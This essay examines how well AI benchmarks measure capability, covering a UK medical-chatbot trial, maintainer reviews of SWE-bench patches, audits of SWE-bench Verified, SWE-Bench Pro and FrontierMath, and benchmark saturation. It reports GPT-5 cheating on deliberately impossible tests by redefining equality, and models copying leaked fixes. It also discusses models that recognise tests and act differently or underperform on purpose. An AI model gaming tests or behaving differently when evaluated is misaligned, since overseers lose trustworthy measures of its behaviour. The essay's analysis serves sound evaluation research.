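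Two earlier studies applied this method to language models. Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the scores of 29 models, and the one they named "comprehension" was closely related to the number of parameters. Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variation in the scores of 591 models, and they compared it with the general factor in human intelligence tests.

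Ryan Kearns, the second author of the Oxford benchmark review, suspected that such factors mostly reflected model size. Larger models tend to do better on most tasks, and human test-takers have no equivalent of a parameter count. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* proposes a "structured capabilities model" that includes size explicitly:

ability = w × log(number of parameters) + remainder

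score = loadings × abilities + error

Model size affects abilities, which in turn affect scores. Two models of the same size can still differ in ability, and an odd score on one benchmark can be treated as error instead of distorting the ability estimates. Because size is on a logarithmic scale, growing from 1 to 10 billion parameters counts as much as growing from 10 to 100 billion. Kearns also converted the scores so they could follow an S-shaped curve that starts at the level of guessing and flattens towards 100%.

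Kearns used OpenLLM leaderboard scores for 4,395 openly available models on 19 sets of puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes detecting sarcasm and keeping track of objects as people swap them. Model size alone accounted for 12% to 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the task. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it was still 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of size. Size therefore explains only part of the agreement between the tasks.

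An ordinary latent-factor model produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. In Kearns's model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The first covered tasks such as counting objects, and the second involved reasoning and common sense. The third, which appeared mainly in the largest language models, covered tasks that needed many steps. Kearns concludes that the ordinary model's dominant factor was a stand-in for the size of the language models.

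The results don't support this explanation very well. When Kearns used the S-shaped curve but left size out, the three largest factors had shares of 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as before. So the dominant factor disappeared even without information about size. Its apparent dominance may have come largely from fitting straight lines to curved relationships.

Including size improved two standard measures that weigh a model's fit against its complexity, though it slightly worsened the fit itself. For each task in turn, Kearns then used abilities estimated from the other 18 tasks, together with the lowest 80% of scores on that task, to predict the highest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for Kearns's model, 1.47 for a rival method without an error term and 3.56 for size alone.

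Kearns's model beat the rival on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of the average advantage came from a single task, which describes a person's day and asks when they could have gone somewhere else. Predictions from size alone were less accurate than both on every task. This is stronger evidence that benchmark scores contain information about a model beyond its size.

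### What a general factor would mean

If one factor does account for most of the differences between models, a model's average score over many benchmarks should predict fairly well how it will do on another benchmark of the same kind. Separate scores for reasoning and knowledge would then add little, at least for comparing models that differ widely. Combined scales such as Epoch AI's depend on the assumption that there is one main factor.

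A strong general factor would not show that chatbots have a general intelligence. Among children aged 4 to 16, those with bigger feet know more words, because both feet and vocabulary grow with age. The relation nearly vanishes among children who are all ten. Similarly, the open models in Desai and colleagues' study range from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, so almost any two tests will tend to agree on which models are better. Five leading chatbots are more like children of the same age, and differences in particular skills may matter much more to someone choosing between them.

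Benchmarks agreed more after researchers gave the models equal practice for the tests. So although unequal practice could also make some models look better in general, it is unlikely to be the main reason benchmarks agree.

All these correlations are between benchmarks. A fault that all the benchmarks share could strengthen a general factor without making that factor more useful. For example, most benchmark questions contain the information the model needs, but people who ask a chatbot for help often leave some of it out.

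### Medical advice with real people

A trial in Britain shows how much that can matter. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults short descriptions of a medical problem and asked them to imagine having it at home. Participants chose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the best action for each, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

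The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would, which was mostly a search engine or a health website. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table compares what the models did alone with what they mentioned to participants.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when alone (%) | Mentioned one to the participant (%) | Chose the best action when alone (%) |
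|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 65.7 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2 | 67.0 | 48.8 |
| Command R+ | 90.8 | 73.2 | 55.5 |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the best action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

Participants missed the right answer for two reasons. First, they didn't always give the models enough information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message left out part of what the model needed. Second, participants often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so participants did only slightly better than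 if they had chosen from the suggestions at random.

The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean, Payne and colleagues then checked whether a benchmark could have predicted these results. They took 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, which draws on medical licensing exams. The models usually passed, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people using them did on the matching scenarios. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while the people using it scored under 20% on the scenarios.

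The gap between those scores is convincing, but the missing correlation is weaker evidence. MedQA had only six matching questions on tinnitus and ten on bleeding around the brain, so chance could have hidden a real relation. The comparison also tests whether MedQA predicts which scenarios people will find hard. Hardt's more modest claim is that a benchmark can put models in the right order, and three models are too few to test that.

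Simulated users were a poor substitute for real ones. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations, telling it to use simple language and show no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. Their results also varied much too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the best action or none did. Their results weakly predicted people's choice of action and didn't predict the conditions people named.

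Nobody in the trial was ill, and worry about a real illness might make people more or less careful. The trial ran from August to October 2024, so all three models are several generations old, and newer ones may ask better questions. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how safe today's chatbots are, but it does show that a high exam score was not enough to predict success with users.

Bean, Payne and colleagues recommend testing such systems with real users before companies or health services offer them to patients. When it announced the study, the Oxford Internet Institute compared these tests to clinical trials for new medicines. The cost need not be prohibitive, since participants received £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total, though doctors' and researchers' time would add a lot to that. Delay is a bigger obstacle, because the results appeared in a journal 16 months after the last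 participant finished.

### What newer medical studies add

Some later research addresses the faults that the British trial exposed. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 people compared an ordinary chatbot with one that asked for more details before answering. They preferred the second, and rated it as more helpful and better tailored to them. Asking for details might fix the problem of incomplete first messages, but the study didn't measure whether people reached the right conclusion.

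The way testers phrase a patient's message affects the results. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2, on 17 invented cases. The models chose the right level of urgency 66.1% of the time with realistic messages and 61.2% with minimal ones. No real patients took part, so the study doesn't show which version best predicts real use.

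For *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), Tan, Thompson and colleagues at Google had 802 American adults prepare for medical appointments with either a specially designed chatbot or a simpler one built on the same model. Clinicians' ratings of the conversations did not correlate significantly with the participants' ratings. An expert's verdict on a chatbot's answers may therefore be a poor guide to whether patients find them useful, and vice versa. Because both groups used a chatbot, we can't tell from the study whether either chatbot was better than a search engine.

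A small study tested a chatbot with 98 patients at a Boston clinic before their appointments. According to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, in more than half of cases the chatbot's suggestions included the diagnosis that doctors later confirmed. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the supervising doctors never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, but also that the study had no comparison group. These results are encouraging, though patients at home would not have a doctor watching.

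Users' training seems to matter a lot. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students worked on written cases, and half of the students used a language model. Those with the model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. Medical students know which symptoms to report and can judge a list of suggestions, the two steps where members of the public had trouble. A benchmark of medical knowledge might therefore predict success with one group of users but not another.

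None of these studies repeats the British trial with newer models, so they don't show how much of the gap between exam scores and users' results remains.

### Code that passes its tests

Programming should be an easier case, because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from real software projects. A model receives a description of a problem and writes a change to the code, called a patch. The benchmark counts the patch as correct if it passes the project's automated tests. A project's maintainers also ask whether the code is clear, follows the project's conventions and leaves everything else working.

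METR, a research group that evaluates AI, had four maintainers from three of these projects review patches as they normally would. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports the results for 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

Maintainers can be inconsistent reviewers, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these. METR therefore scaled the scores so that 68% approval counted as 100%, and 34% approval as 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still an average of 24.2 percentage points below the automated ones. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been good enough to accept.

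Some rejected patches failed to solve the problem or broke other code, while others were only badly written. The benchmark can't detect poor code quality, even when models differ in it. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed the automated tests almost equally often (61 and 60 patches), but the maintainers found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse.

METR doesn't conclude that the benchmark is worthless or that the models were incapable of better work. The models had one attempt at each problem, whereas a human programmer would usually get comments and revise the patch. The maintainers' scores also rose from older models to newer ones, as the benchmark scores did. They may have risen 9.6 points a year more slowly, but this estimate is uncertain and shrinks when METR counts only models that were the best at their release. The evidence fits Hardt's view fairly well, because the benchmark scores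 exaggerated how useful the models were but still helped show which were better.

A model can also pass automated tests without doing the task. Reiter describes an experiment called ImpossibleBench, in which the tests contradict each other. In one case, the same calculation must give both 4 and 5, so a model can pass only by cheating, for example by changing what "equals" means in the program. GPT-5 cheated in 76% of cases. The tests were deliberately impossible, so this figure doesn't show how often GPT-5 would cheat on ordinary work.

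Reiter would rather directly measure how AI affects people's work, but notes such studies are very rare. METR ran one in early 2025 and found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. At the time, the best models could solve 40–52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. The review of patches suggests that AI can score this well and still slow developers down partly because somebody has to find and fix the faults that the automated tests miss.

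### If a model recognises the test

Even a realistic test can mislead if the model behaves differently during it. Volkswagen once sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The measurements were accurate, but they didn't apply to the cars on the road. A chatbot could have a similar fault without anyone planning it, because test questions often have a recognisable style and training may have taught the model to respond to that style in a particular way.

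This is a greater danger for safety benchmarks than for most tests of ability. A model can't solve a hard maths problem just by recognising a test, unless it can also recall or look up the answer. But a model that can refuse dangerous requests might do so only when they look like tests. If it refused 99% of such requests on a benchmark and 90% in ordinary conversations, it would fail ten times as often in those conversations as on the benchmark. A model could also do worse on a test on purpose, for instance if its training had led it to hide a dangerous ability.

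If a model recognises every benchmark as a test, its scores could agree perfectly across them and still fail to predict how it behaves elsewhere. Better answer keys, more questions and comparisons between benchmarks wouldn't help. Hidden questions would help only if they didn't look like test questions.

Researchers can check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test by giving it the same request twice, worded once like a benchmark question and once like ordinary conversation. A difference in behaviour would be a warning but not proof, since wording alone can change a model's answers. Desai and colleagues found that a multiple-choice refusal benchmark produced model rankings closer to those of other multiple-choice benchmarks than to those of refusal benchmarks with written answers. Models recognising the test could explain this result, but so could the difference between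 choosing an answer and writing one. To separate these explanations, researchers would need records of how the same models behave with real users, and the companies that run the chatbots hold most of those.

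## What happened to benchmarks that were repaired

The programming benchmark SWE-bench, the maths benchmark FrontierMath and the Open LLM Leaderboard have each had at least one large repair, so their histories offer some evidence on whether repairs last.

| Repair | Faults it addressed | Time to the next announced fault | The next fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (August 2024) | Unfair tests, vague tasks | 18 months | Unfair tests again, and leaked solutions |
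| Move to SWE-Bench Pro (February 2026) | Unfair tests, leaked solutions | 4½ months | Unfair tests again, vague tasks, and tests that were too lax |
| Second Open LLM Leaderboard (June 2024) | Scores near the ceiling, leaks, errors | 9 months | Newer abilities missing |
| FrontierMath v2 (June 2026) | Errors in 42% of the problems | 3 months | Scores near the ceiling |

The times end when a fault was announced, which may be long after it arose. Verified already contained unfair tests when it was released, so that repair was incomplete. Leaks that build up after a repair are better evidence that heavy use spoils a benchmark. These projects are famous partly because things went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often repairs fail.

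### SWE-bench Verified

Researchers released SWE-bench in 2023, with tasks based on reported problems that the programmers of 12 open-source Python projects had already fixed. A model's patch has to pass two sets of hidden automated tests, one that checks whether the patch solves the problem and one that checks whether everything else still works.

Programmers had written many of the tests in SWE-bench to check their own fixes, so some tests rejected patches that solved the problem in a different way. Some issue reports were too vague to act on, and some tests failed because of the operating system or the version of Python. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewing each task, and kept 500. It released these as SWE-bench Verified, along with the reviewers' annotations (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024).

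Companies routinely reported SWE-bench Verified scores when launching models, but by early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks explained the slowdown, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of those tasks.

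That figure covers only the hard tasks. It comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, and the true share may be higher because the audit left out the other 362 tasks. A model that solved every task except those 82 would score 83.6%, so the best models were already close to the highest score they could legitimately get.

Most of the faults were old ones. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct patch didn't need. One task's tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description had left out. For example, the programmers of SymPy, a mathematics library, had solved three problems with one fix. The task description covered only one of the three, but the tests checked all of them. In 2024, three reviewers had checked each task and missed such faults.

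The leaks were a newer problem. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the description didn't specify, but the model's written reasoning included the fact that Django, the software being fixed, had added it around version 4.1. To look for memorised answers, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task. All three reproduced parts of some fixes or descriptions exactly. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them in its prompts, so OpenAI used another model to check for that. OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks each model had memorised, so we can't tell how much the leaks raised scores.

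OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still runs 484 of its tasks, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*.

### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers use Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro until better tests existed. Pro has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, and further tasks from private code. *SWE-Bench Pro Public* reports that when Pro came out in September 2025, the best models scored about 23% on it, compared with over 70% on Verified. The Center for AI Safety moved its public dashboard to Pro, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. OpenAI had found some leaks in Pro too, but they were rarer than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

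The best score on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, two months after recommending Pro, it put a note about evidence of memorisation beside the model's Pro score. Models could also find answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, dropped Pro after some models copied fixes from the projects' records of past changes.

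In July, OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then examined these in detail, with a researcher making the final decision, and 200 were confirmed as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Software engineers also reviewed the 286 tasks, with five engineers on each, and judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

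A score of 80.3% is suspicious when so many tasks are broken. It means the model passed 587 tasks, but the engineers counted only 482 sound ones, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some of those had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. The model must have passed at least 36 other broken tasks in some other way, perhaps by inferring the unstated requirements from the surrounding code, by guessing or by remembering the fix.

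OpenAI's timing made people doubt its motives. It published the audit a day before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. Elon Musk's Grok 4.5 had just overtaken OpenAI on Pro, and Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026) quotes the complaint that OpenAI was a sore loser changing the exam.

The faults were real, whatever the motive. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a page on the forum LessWrong, includes an outsider's audit of the whole benchmark, which found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. The auditor told the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply. But a company chooses when to audit, and it has more reason to look for faults in a test on which it trails its competitors. If every company chose its audits this way, faults that raised the leader's score would be the last to be found.

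SWE-bench, Verified and Pro all took their tasks and many of their tests from the history of existing projects. Each repair filtered or replaced the tasks but kept this method, which explains why the same faults kept returning. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for testing models. None of the SWE-bench repairs tried this more expensive approach, so their record is poor evidence against it.

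If a task description lists every requirement, the tests can be strict and fair, but the task no longer resembles ordinary work. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, a mid-2026 rival, shows a Pro task whose instructions run to 6,008 characters and mention about 39 names from the code. Snorkel's own tasks read like short messages from a colleague. Fixed tests can't anticipate every reasonable response to such a message, so an AI agent writes tests to suit each submitted solution. This allows more realistic tasks, but people have to trust the agent's judgement.

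Newer coding benchmarks are already getting repairs. Meta released ProgramBench in May 2026, with 200 tasks in which a model must rebuild a program that it can run but not read. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* has 50 new tasks of the same kind, with extra checks for unfair tests and loopholes. Vetto also recommends such tasks for training, because their many small tests make it possible to reward a model for partial progress. It keeps the 50 test tasks held out, but a developer that trains on similar ones will be better prepared for them.

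### FrontierMath

Mathematicians wrote FrontierMath's problems and other mathematicians checked them. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, and another program marks the answer right or wrong. The original set had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the 50 hardest in Tier 4.

Estimates of the number of errors in FrontierMath kept rising. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, had a random sample of problems reviewed a second time and found that about 1 in 20 needed correcting. Later, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* put the known uncorrected errors at 2% and allowed for 10% to be safe. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked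 the flagged errors, the total came to 42%.

Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 of FrontierMath and removed 5, and in Tier 4 it corrected 12 and removed 7, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. That left 338 problems. Some corrections changed the wording and others changed how the answer is checked, according to the wiki systems-analysis.ru. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose but the ranking stayed broadly the same. The same happened when experts repaired Humanity's Last Exam.

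Experts had reviewed every FrontierMath problem but missed most of the errors. The AI-assisted review found them because models had become good enough to dispute the answer key. This is encouraging for repairing old benchmarks, but the answer key to a hard test may become most reliable only once the test is no longer hard for models.

FrontierMath's Tier 4 was corrected and later saturated. In July 2025 the best model scored about 5%, or two or three of the 48 problems that Epoch kept private. GPT-5 Pro later solved six, or eight if we combine two runs, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 88% on the corrected version, about ten points more than on the old one, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, missing one of the corrected version's 41 private problems, and solved the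 last problem that had defeated every earlier model. Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

The scores aren't perfectly comparable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that in November 2025 Epoch let models write ten times as much text per problem because they kept hitting the length limit. Corrections then raised the scores again. But neither change comes close to explaining a rise from 5% to 97.6%.

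Leaks are a more serious worry, because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions. Epoch withheld the other 20. Five of the eight problems that GPT-5 Pro solved were among those 20, the opposite of what we would expect if the access had helped. Epoch later removed seven problems, so at least 13 of the 20 remained, and Astra solved at least 12 of those. This is strong evidence that the models really learned to solve such problems, but it covers only problems whose answers a program can check, not proof writing.

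### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, started the Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023 because its researchers couldn't reproduce the scores developers had published. The leaderboard tested every model on the same questions under the same conditions, and covered more than 7,000 models in about a year.

In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced all the benchmarks on its leaderboard. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* gives three reasons. Models had reached ordinary human scores on MMLU and two other tests. GSM8K and TruthfulQA had got into some training data. There were also errors, including a GSM8K scoring rule that cut a model off when it wrote a colon. Some models from the Chinese company 01.AI had scored zero on GSM8K for this reason, but did quite well on the much harder maths problems in the new version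 of the leaderboard.

The redesign also changed how the leaderboard combined scores. A model that guesses gets about 50% on a test with two options but 0% on a test with written answers, so a plain average gives it credit for guessing. The new formula was

adjusted score = 100 × (score − guess)/(100 − guess)

with anything below the guessing level counted as zero. Suppose model A scores 0 on a written test and 52 on a two-option test, while B scores 10 and 40. A has the higher plain average, 26 against 25. After the adjustment, A's scores are 0 and 4 and B's are 10 and 0, so B leads by 5 to 2. That is fairer, since A had shown almost no ability on either test.

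This repair was thorough, but the second version of the leaderboard lasted nine months. Hugging Face closed it to new models on 13 March 2025, after testing 4,576. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, the leaderboard's creators considered it obsolete because models were getting better at long reasoning and at working as agents, which its six benchmarks did not test. The stated reason was a change in what people wanted to measure, rather than any of the three faults that had prompted the redesign.

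The day after the closure, burtenshaw listed community leaderboards that could share the work, so that nobody would have to rely on one company to test every model. One user replied angrily that other leaderboards mostly served big developers, and that replacing the questions every few months would have been enough. Hugging Face had already replaced all the benchmarks once and could have done so again, but it would have had to keep paying to test thousands of models on new and more expensive tasks.

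### How many benchmarks wear out

A few famous cases can't show how common this is. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 text benchmarks. Many came from 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and the researchers added others to cover more languages and formats. The paper defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell the models apart and near the highest the benchmark allows.

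They measured this with the scores of the five best models. If s₁ is the best score, s₅ the fifth best and n the number of questions, then

saturation index = exp(−(s₁ − s₅)²/SE²)

where SE is the standard error of the gap between the two scores. The index is close to 1 when the gap is much smaller than its standard error, and close to 0 when it is much larger. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation (0.7 or more). The share rose from 42.9% of benchmarks up to two years old to 54.5% of those over five years old, though the trend could be chance.

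The "nearly half" figure depends heavily on how the team calculated SE. They used the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so that a few enormous benchmarks wouldn't dominate the results. A test with 500 questions therefore counts as if it had about 22. If its best model scores 80% and its fifth best 77%, SE is about 12 points and the index is 0.94 (very high). With all 500 questions, SE would be 2.6 points and the index 0.26 (low). When the team recalculated the index using the full number of questions, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18.3% kept the same label on the five-label scale.

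The index also leaves out half of the definition of saturation. Akhtar and colleagues treat the best score so far as the ceiling, so the best model always reaches it. A very hard test on which five models all scored 5% would count as saturated, although most of it remained unsolved. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this and call such cases stagnation.

Their most surprising claim is that hiding the questions doesn't help. They found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, and advise designers not to rely on secrecy alone. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. If hiding questions cut the rate of saturation from a half to a quarter, we would expect one of the four to be saturated instead of two, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance. The advice is still sensible, because secrecy protects against leaks and models can reach the ceiling without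 them, as FrontierMath shows.

Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the saturation formula depends on the standard error, which shrinks as the number of questions grows. Benchmarks assembled by experts were also less saturated than others of similar age. The experts may have written better questions, or only harder ones.

### Progress or decay

Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation of a sound benchmark can simply mean that models have mastered the task. A score near 100% is a problem only if people still treat small differences between top scores as meaningful, or if models reached it without mastering the task.

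Comparing models' scores with the highest score a model can honestly get helps to tell these cases apart. On Tier 4, a model still got nearly everything right after the errors were removed, including problems its developer had never had access to. On Verified, gains slowed just short of 83.6%, as faulty tests would cause. On Pro, the best score was well above the share of sound tasks, so lax tests, lucky guesses or leaks must have raised it. Models can also improve while a benchmark becomes less reliable. As this was happening to Verified, the project maintainers who reviewed models' patches for METR accepted more from newer models than from older ones.

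In *Good leaderboards gamed*, Reiter (2025) blames companies for gaming SWE-bench and Chatbot Arena, the two language-model leaderboards Reiter most respected. Reiter argues that a high ranking was worth real money, especially from investors, and that complex tests were probably easier to game than multiple-choice ones. The incentive is real, but it doesn't explain most of the problems auditors later found in the SWE-bench family. A test can require a function name that the task never stated without anyone gaming it, and public code gets into training data by accident. Money better explains why companies kept advertising the scores after they had seen signs of memorisation.

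### Publishing an audit trail

Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Under it, anyone who publishes a score should also publish how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, what hidden requirements its tests contain, what they did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, they should also report a separate score for that part.

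SWE-Bench Pro shows how much the second score could matter. The best model failed 144 tasks. Based on the published figures, its score on the 482 sound tasks could be anywhere from 70% (338 solved), if all the failures were on sound tasks, to 100%, if they were all among the 249 tasks that engineers judged broken. OpenAI could have narrowed this range with little effort by publishing its verdict on each task, but as Ganhotra notes, it published only the totals.

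An audit trail cannot show errors that the audit missed. OpenAI published its reviewers' annotations in 2024, and Verified still had at least 82 faulty tasks. An honest trail for FrontierMath in 2025 would have shown errors in about 1 problem in 20, when the true figure was more than eight times as high, and readers might have trusted the scores more because of it. A trail is most useful if outsiders can redo the audit with better tools, but they need access to the tasks, which is difficult to provide when the questions have to stay secret.

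The second score could still be inflated, because OpenAI's audit of Verified looked only at tasks that its o3 model often failed. Removing the faulty ones would raise scores but leave in place any task that o3 had passed through a lax test or a leak. Auditors should also check a random sample of passed tasks. Publishing the hidden requirements would make the tasks easier, since a model could learn the function names that the tests demand. Putting the requirements in the task or fixing the tests would be better.

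Ganhotra wants the rule to cover companies' private benchmarks too. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal coding test, up from 68.5% for the previous model, but gave no results for rivals' models and no details of what the test contained or how it had been checked. With an audit trail, customers would at least know what the number refers to. They would still be relying on the company that wrote the test, ran it and sells the model, unless it let outsiders see the questions.

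## What benchmarks are built and used for

OpenAI used a benchmark for promotion when it advertised GPT-5.5's score on a coding test it had written and run itself. Some critics think promotion is the purpose of benchmarks, and that nobody ever really meant them to measure capability. This claim is partly historical, so we can check it against what benchmark creators intended.

### A contest for research money

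Today's benchmarks descend from contests that DARPA, the US military's research-funding agency, set up in the 1980s. Koch and Peterson (2024) traced this history in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, using 45 interviews, archives and data on 90,000 papers. For decades DARPA had given a few leading AI laboratories millions of dollars a year with little oversight. Its managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work. According to a history DARPA commissioned, during presentations they watched the speaker and the other grant-holders for signs of nervousness.

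Speech recognition had an especially poor reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared its appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget for the field, proposed what became the common task framework, a way to show immediately what the money was buying. DARPA would choose a task and hold a competition in which every team's program transcribed the same recordings, which no team had heard before. The team whose program got the most words right would win the grant, and all teams would have to share their methods.

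Another manager, Charles Wayne, ran the first contest in 1987. Carnegie Mellon University entered a rule-based program, and the company BBN entered one that learned statistical patterns from recordings. BBN's program won narrowly, although linguists had dismissed the statistical approach as "dumb engineering". Five more teams joined the following year, when the statistical approach won easily.

The score was crude, since a program lost as much for missing "the" as for missing "not", but it settled a question that years of argument had not. DARPA's motive was to justify its spending, but the contest did measure how well programs could turn speech into text. It did not measure general intelligence, which nobody involved needed it to do.

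Later benchmarks kept the competition but dropped some of the safeguards. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recounts that in the late 1980s a graduate student, David Aha, began collecting datasets that anyone could download. Researchers split each dataset into training and test portions and promised to train only on the first. DARPA's teams could not train on the test recordings because they didn't have them, but the new system relied on trust. Beating the best previous score also became almost a condition of publication at the main machine learning conferences. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that scientists gradually came to use benchmarks for claims that the original designs could not support.

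Koch and Peterson think the contests also narrowed the field. If researchers need a record score to publish, their safest choice is a small improvement to the leading method. After 2013, papers on neural networks multiplied while work on rival methods stagnated. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of criticisms from several disciplines, draws on this history to argue that benchmarks favour methods that improve with more data and computing power, even if those methods are harder to explain or use more energy.

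Benchmarks were probably only one cause of this shift. Koch and Peterson also point to faster chips, larger datasets and the growing influence of technology companies. If they are right that benchmarks helped neural networks take over, it was because neural networks were more accurate on the tasks. The criticism is that accuracy crowded out other goals, not that the scores measured nothing.

### What the makers said they measured

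Chatbot benchmark makers have had broader aims than DARPA did. Baack and colleagues read the papers behind five general-knowledge benchmarks that companies often cite. The table compares the makers' aims with their questions.

| Benchmark | What its makers wanted | Largest subjects |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | To test how well models learn and apply knowledge from their training text | Science, technology and maths (33%) |
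| MMLU-Pro | To add harder questions that need more reasoning | Maths (11%), physics (11%) |
| MMMU | To test college-level knowledge and reasoning with text and images | Engineering (26%), science (23%) |
| GPQA Diamond | To support research on supervising AI when its answers are hard to check | Chemistry (47%), physics (43%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | To test closed-ended questions at the edge of academic knowledge | Maths (41%) |

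MMLU's makers meant it to measure models' knowledge, so the claim that benchmarks were never meant to measure capability is false in this case. They thought that earlier tests covered mainly linguistic skill, while models were absorbing knowledge of many other subjects from their training text. Whether MMLU measures that knowledge well is a separate question.

The critics are closer to the truth about GPQA. Its creators made the answers hard to look up so that researchers could study how people might supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Companies instead cite GPQA scores as evidence of scientific reasoning. The questions may still suit that use, but companies can't show this by pointing to GPQA's original purpose.

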